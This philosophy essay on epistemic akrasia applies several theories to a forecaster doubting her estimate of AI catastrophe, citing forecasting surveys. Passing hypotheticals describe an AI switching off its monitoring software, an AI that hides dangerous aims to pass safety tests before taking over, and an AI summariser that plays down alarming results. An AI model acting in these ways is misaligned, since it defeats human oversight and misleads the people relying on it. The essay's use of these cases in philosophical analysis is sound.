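By Armod's own standards, a credence of 0.95 would be more rational and more accurate, yet he is right to stay at 0.75. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should be 0.6 confident of heads, although a credence of 1 has a lower expected inaccuracy (0.4 instead of 0.48) if inaccuracy is the distance between credence and truth value. Many philosophers prefer to use the square of that distance, which avoids this result, but Armod's credence can be rational even if he has never heard of that measure.

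Christensen now explains the difference by what the akratic person takes rationality to be, because that affects what else her evidence of irrationality shows. Stu does a calculation and then learns that he is short of oxygen. He should lose confidence in his answer even if he has no concept of rationality, because he knows that people short of oxygen often get such calculations wrong. Anya's tiredness likewise gives her a reason to doubt the dosage, and the further thought that her confidence is irrational gives her no additional reason.

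When Chitra's teachers convince her that her belief about the sandwich is irrational, they give her no reason to change it, because their arguments are not about bread. Christensen compares this to learning that a die is red when one wants to know whether it will land on two. Berto did receive news that called for a change of mind, but he took it into account when he reversed his first judgment. His later conclusion that his new judgment is irrational gives him no reason to change his mind again.

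## The forecaster who doubts her own estimate of AI catastrophe

Leila, a professional risk forecaster, has a credence of 0.6 that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. She counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is essentially how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it. But she is 0.8 confident that her evidence supports a credence of at most 0.1.

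She has some grounds for this second opinion. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Leila's credence is six times the higher figure.

Horowitz, Lasonen-Aarnio, Weatherson, Titelbaum and Christensen have not judged Leila's case, so the verdicts below are inferred from their views. The verdicts depend on why she doubts her estimate.

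### How much doubt a credence of 0.6 allows

According to Simple Trust, Leila should be at most 0.1 confident of a catastrophe on the supposition that her evidence supports at most 0.1. Even if she is certain of a catastrophe in all the remaining cases, her credence should be no higher than:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

She could obey the principle by lowering her credence to 0.28. She could also keep it at 0.6, but then her confidence that her evidence makes a catastrophe unlikely would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.44. If she changes neither opinion, she must be at least 0.4 confident that a catastrophe will happen even though her evidence makes it unlikely (0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4), and she then needs some reason to think that her evidence is misleading.

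Tomas, her colleague, also has a credence of 0.6, but he thinks the rational credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The average of these is:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6

Tomas is certain that his estimate of 0.6 is not exactly what his evidence supports, but he has no more reason to lower it than to raise it. He is 0.3 confident of a catastrophe on the supposition that the rational credence is 0.3, and 0.9 confident on the supposition that it is 0.9. His opinions don't conflict, although in one sense he doubts his estimate even more than Leila doubts hers.

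Leila could also say "AI catastrophe is likely, but my evidence probably does not support that" without breaking Simple Trust. If she were 0.8 confident only that her evidence supports at most 0.5, the upper limit on her credence would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is the credence she has. Her actual case conflicts with Simple Trust because 0.1 is so far below 0.6.

### Whether both numbers answer the same question

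Some people who sound like Leila are not akratic, because their two numbers are about different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates of extinction may disagree because they make different assumptions about safeguards, misuse or recovery. The choice of outcome matters too. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared the arrival of AI as capable as humans with various groups of past events. Depending on the group, the probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, while the probability of AI control over the resources humans now hold ranged from 5% to 60%. Someone could therefore consistently be 0.6 confident that AI will take control and think her evidence supports at most 0.1 confidence in extinction.

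A person's gut feeling may also differ from her considered opinion. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the risk of AI taking over, describes this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. In 2021 he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65) if such AI exists. He realised that he would be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he actually faced machines better than people at science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

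If Leila's 0.6 were only a feeling of dread, and she planned and bet as though the probability were 0.1, her credence would arguably be 0.1. So let us suppose that she plans and bets as though the probability were 0.6.

Carlsmith's essay gives a limit much like Leila's, but uses a person's later credence instead of the rational one. Suppose a forecaster is 0.8 confident that in five years, having learned more, she will have a credence of at most 0.1. If she trusts her later self to respond well to what she learns, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might have then, which again is at most 0.28. Carlsmith derives that nobody should be more than 50% confident that their credence will double, and admits that his own credence doubled soon afterward.

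This trust has exceptions. A man with a phobia of flying knows he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but this gives him no reason to think so today. People can also expect to change their minds without thinking they are irrational now. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, people in a boat are 80% confident that there is a waterfall ahead and think 10% of such waterfalls are deadly, so their credence that they will die is 8%. They expect it to rise to 10% when they fail to see a sign saying there is no waterfall, but their present evidence supports 8%.

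### Worried friends

Leila works with people who worry about AI, and she began to worry after she joined them. She may therefore suspect that their influence, rather than the evidence, explains her estimate.

Some survey results encourage this suspicion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event, surveyed beforehand, gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

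Less worried forecasters also have reasons to doubt themselves. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from experts and from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the predictions whose outcomes were known by then. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. If Leila corrects for her friends' alarm, she should also consider whether calmer forecasters have been too slow to notice how fast AI is improving.

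It is hard to know how large a correction to make. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* multiplies the probabilities of a series of claims to get a 37.5% probability of AI catastrophe, which seemed far too high to its author. Corrections for bias and other factors brought it down to 3.38%, though the author raised it again a year later. The corrections divided the odds of catastrophe by about 17. The same correction would take Leila from 0.6 to about 0.08, so it could explain why she thinks her evidence supports at most 0.1.

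This writer was not akratic, because 3.38% was the writer's actual opinion and 37.5% was only what the arguments suggested before correction. Leila has worked out her correction but not made it. Horowitz would probably treat her like Sam, the tired detective. Pressure from friends can make a person misread evidence about AI, but it doesn't make that evidence misleading, so it gives Leila no reason to go against the evidence by being 0.4 confident that a catastrophe is coming.

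Christensen would also tell Leila to lower her credence. In one of his examples, a teacher learns that men like him tend to give higher marks to papers with white male names on them. Unless he grades anonymously, he should become less confident in his marks, even if he has never noticed any bias in himself. He doesn't need a theory of rationality to see this. Leila could similarly read arguments about AI without knowing who wrote them. Until she does, she has the same reason to trust her estimate less.

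Weatherson would object that Leila's friendships are not evidence about AI. If her arguments and data support 0.6, he would let her keep it, and could add that she may rationally believe they don't support it. But his account of tired doctors suggests an ordinary way her friendships could matter. Part of her case for 0.6 may be that she has never heard a good reply to certain arguments. If her friends seldom discuss replies, not having heard one is only weak evidence that none exists, and her credence should fall for that reason. The point also applies to people who have seldom heard the arguments for worrying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a survey in which Severin Field found that experts disagree partly because some are more familiar than others with the main considerations about AI safety.

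Lasonen-Aarnio would first ask whether Leila's total evidence, including what she knows about her friends, still supports a credence of 0.6. If it does, the credence is a success by Lasonen-Aarnio's standard. But Leila is disposed to keep an alarming opinion even when she thinks it has little support, and in most groups of worried people this disposition would preserve opinions that are in fact poorly supported.

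Titelbaum would say that Leila has made a mistake somewhere, since she is akratic. If her evidence requires a credence near 0.6, her mistake is to think that it supports at most 0.1, however suspicious her friendships look. If it supports at most 0.1, her mistake is her credence in a catastrophe. She can't tell from his thesis which mistake she has made.

This source of doubt seems to give her a strong reason to lower her credence. But she can't say by how much, because she has no record of past AI catastrophes against which to measure her bias. If she is honest about this doubt, she may end up in a state like Tomas's, with several candidates for the rational credence and her own credence somewhere between them.

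### A report she may or may not know to be true

Leila could also be unsure what her evidence is. Suppose an engineer has told her that an AI system repeatedly switched off the software monitoring it. Suppose also that her evidence supports a 0.6 probability of catastrophe if she knows this happened, but only 0.1 if all she has is the engineer's word and that isn't good enough for knowledge. In fact, the engineer is reliable and she does know that it happened, but she is 0.8 confident that she doesn't.

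If evidence is whatever a person knows, the incident is part of Leila's evidence and 0.6 is rational. Her doubt may be rational too, since people don't always know what they know. Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson both rely on this possibility, so they have some reason to accept her combination of opinions. Lasonen-Aarnio could still criticise her for a habit of relying on reports she takes to be hearsay.

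Horowitz accepts this kind of akrasia in Rosa's case, but Rosa could use facts about her eyesight to explain why her evidence about the dart was falsity-guiding. Leila can offer only a circular explanation. She might say that her evidence is too reassuring if it leaves out the incident, because the incident really happened. But this relies on her knowing that it happened, which she doubts. Horowitz's view therefore seems to count against Leila.

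Christensen would probably say that whether Leila should lower her estimate depends on why she doubts it. If she thinks the engineer may have invented the story, she has a reason to doubt that the incident happened, and so to be less confident of a catastrophe. But if a philosophy book has persuaded her that nobody can know anything from testimony, she has learned nothing about the engineer or the AI system and can stay at 0.6.

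Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis doesn't apply to the forecaster, because she is mistaken about her situation, not about what rationality requires in it. He could set her case aside, as he does with the unmarked clock.

In practice, forecasters' doubts about their evidence are usually less clear-cut. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, while on others the argument for catastrophe sounds too specific to be likely. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once. If Leila gives 0.6 on a day when the alarming evidence is vivid and thinks on another day that her evidence supports 0.1, she has changed her mind without noticing, and she is akratic only if she holds both opinions at the same time.

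### No reference class

A critic might persuade Leila that nobody can have a rational credence in an event like AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare such estimates with car insurance. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. Existential risk from AI has no reference class, so Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates based on past observations are unreliable. Their conclusion is about policy, but it also raises a question about belief, since Leila would still have her credence even if she never told anyone.

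*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* raises a related worry, though it supports the use of probabilities in general. It contrasts the chance that a bridge collapses with someone's estimate that AI will cause doom, and calls the second kind of probability "non-canonical".

These theories do not directly support Leila's belief that her evidence supports at most 0.1. If no credence is rational, then 0.1 is no better than 0.6, and Simple Trust doesn't apply because there is no rational credence for her to trust. She would still be akratic, since she has a credence she thinks is unsupported. If the evidence permits a range of credences, 0.6 may be one of them, and she need not be akratic.

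The forecaster might also have no settled credence. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, thinks again and says one in 10⁴⁰, which is ten billion times higher. It would be silly to accuse her of a huge change of opinion, because she was only producing numbers on demand. He thinks debates about AI catastrophe are very different, but some of the figures people give may be produced in a similar way.

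Leila needs another premise to get from the missing reference class to "at most 0.1". She might think that a rational person must base her credence on the best available comparisons, even poor ones. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method. The catastrophe Leila has in mind is more likely than extinction, but figures like these could persuade her that the rational credence is below 0.1.

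She would then resemble Chitra, except that Chitra's teachers considered inductive beliefs accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI catastrophe *unreliable*. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to trust her forecast less, so Christensen would expect her credence to change. He could let her keep it at 0.6 only if her critics held that careful judgments without a reference class are generally accurate but not rational.

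The available data give her little reason to believe this. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its tournament results, individual forecasters had failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore a limited guide to an unprecedented event, but it doesn't suggest that intuition does better than mechanical comparison.

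But unreliability doesn't imply that the right number is low. If a broken thermometer reads 30 degrees, a person should ignore it, but she shouldn't conclude that the day is cold. Leila has to base her estimate on something else, which may or may not support 0.1.

Horowitz's view gives much the same result as Christensen's. A theory about reference classes doesn't explain why Leila's evidence would point away from the truth, so it excuses her only if it also implies that rational credences differ from accurate ones. Weatherson would compare her to Aki, who kept trusting her friend after accepting a bad argument against testimony. If the theory is false and Leila's evidence supports 0.6, she should keep that credence, and she may also believe the theory if its defenders argue well enough. Lasonen-Aarnio would agree about what the evidence requires, but would add that although ignoring a false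 theory does no harm, the same habit would let Leila ignore a true one.

Titelbaum would deny that Leila could rationally accept a false theory of rational credence, whoever recommended it. But the claim that people forecast badly without a reference class is about human ability, and nobody could discover it by reflection alone. The Fixed Point Thesis is therefore compatible with her being rational in holding a mistaken belief about that, and in lowering her credence as a result.

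### Forecasters who have seen the same evidence

The fourth source of doubt is that equally informed people disagree with her. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 participants, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and experts put it at 12%. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

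Individuals differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists an estimate below 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, while several heads of AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

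*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes from such differences that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This is probably true when one expert calls the danger serious and another calls it absurd. But two people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences if the evidence permits both.

A natural way for Leila to take disagreement into account is to average. If nine forecasters who are as reliable as she is all have a credence of 0.1, the average of the ten opinions is:

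(0.6 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.15

She might want to treat the others as less reliable, but she needs a reason apart from their disagreement with her, or she will be reasoning in a circle, as Sam did about his ten thefts. Their record doesn't give her one. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on them. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risks. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a modest reason to give them more weight on AI, but their 12% is still far below 0.6. The institute also found that the median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to move towards the group.

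Christensen would therefore expect Leila to lower her credence a lot. Suppose she lowers it to 0.15, and someone persuades her that rational people trust their own judgment. She would think her new credence irrational, as Armod did after listening to the older students, but on Christensen's view she could keep it. She would then be akratic in the opposite direction, because she would have a low credence in catastrophe while believing it should be higher.

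Horowitz would use Evidential Calibration to argue for a similar reduction, because Leila's confidence should reflect how reliable she can expect to be on a question that divides equally able people. Lasonen-Aarnio could say that Leila's original credence still matched her evidence if disagreement has not defeated it, but still criticise a disposition to dismiss one's equals.

Weatherson would have her ask the sceptics for their reasons. If one of them knows about a safeguard she has overlooked, that is new evidence about AI, and she should take it into account. If she already understood all their reasons, learning their conclusions would add much less. Participants in the tournament could exchange reasons, since it ran in four stages and rewarded explanations that improved others' forecasts. But many of the reasons behind a forecast are hard to put into words, so the forecast itself may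 be the best available sign of them.

Titelbaum's view looks more moderate here than it did for Greg and the restaurant bill. If the evidence requires 0.6, Leila should keep that credence even when others disagree. But a large and messy body of evidence about the future may permit several credences, and in such cases he now allows disagreement to change a person's view of the subject without changing her view of what is rational. Leila could lower her credence and still think that 0.6 had been a reasonable response to what she knew, without being akratic at any point.

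### An AI that hides its intentions

Leila has one argument that seems to explain why her evidence would mislead her. A dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. She might say that her evidence would therefore look reassuring even just before a catastrophe. If she is right, she resembles Rosa, who had good reason to think that her evidence pointed the wrong way.

To test this, suppose that a catastrophe will happen if and only if an AI system is dangerous, and that Leila is 0.6 confident that the system is dangerous. The system then passes a safety test. How much the result should reassure her depends on how often dangerous systems would pass.

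| Leila's view of dangerous systems | Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that a safe system passes | Rational credence in danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rarely hide what they are | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| They hide it half the time | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| They hide it as well as safe systems behave | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

For the first row, the calculation is:

(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.07

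If Leila has good reason to accept the last row, her *total* evidence supports 0.6, because it includes what she knows about deception as well as the test result. Only someone who ignored deception would conclude that the evidence supports 0.07. Leila can therefore say that the test result is reassuring but her total evidence is not, without being akratic.

She may be unsure whether deception is possible. If she is 0.8 confident in the first row and 0.2 confident in the last, her probability that a dangerous system would pass is 0.23, and the rational credence after a pass is about 0.27. That credence already accounts for her uncertainty about deception, so the uncertainty doesn't entitle her to stay at 0.6 while thinking that the evidence probably supports 0.07.

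In the second row, a pass would mislead her if the system were dangerous, since it would lower her credence from 0.60 to 0.44. But she doesn't know that it is. Good evidence often misleads people when something unlikely turns out to be true, and this gives them no reason to ignore the evidence beforehand.

Leila's evidence also differs from Rosa's. Rosa's evidence was different at each position of the dart and supported Ring only where Ring was false. A deceptive system and a safe one would give Leila the same test result, so her evidence supports the same credence in both cases. Someone who thinks that a person's evidence is whatever she knows might say that a safe system's good behaviour can let Leila know that it is safe, as a red wall lets a person see that it is red. But her evidence would then support danger less when the system was safe, which would make it a better guide to the truth.

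Even if deception is possible, Leila also has to take some comfort from a passed test if a failed one would alarm her. Carlsmith remembers a worried researcher saying in 2018 that he would accept evidence from experience as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. This is inconsistent with the rules of probability. In the second row, a failure would raise Leila's credence to about 0.94, so a pass has to lower it for the two possible results to average out at 0.6. In the last row, neither result would change her credence.

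Carlsmith thinks some dangers may give little warning, and things may look fairly fine until shortly before they go very wrong. A forecaster who has good evidence for this can stay worried through a long run of good results. She should then also believe that her evidence supports her worry. If she can't, the possibility of deception doesn't explain her credence of 0.6.

Deception would threaten her in a different way if it affected her reasoning. Suppose she relies on an AI system to summarise the research for her, and learns that it plays down alarming results. If she knows by how much, she can correct for it, and her total evidence supports the corrected figure. If she doesn't, she may no longer be able to tell whether her evidence supports 0.1, 0.6 or something higher. She would then have reason to spread her confidence over several of these values, as Tomas does, and to stop being 0.8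 confident that her evidence supports at most 0.1.
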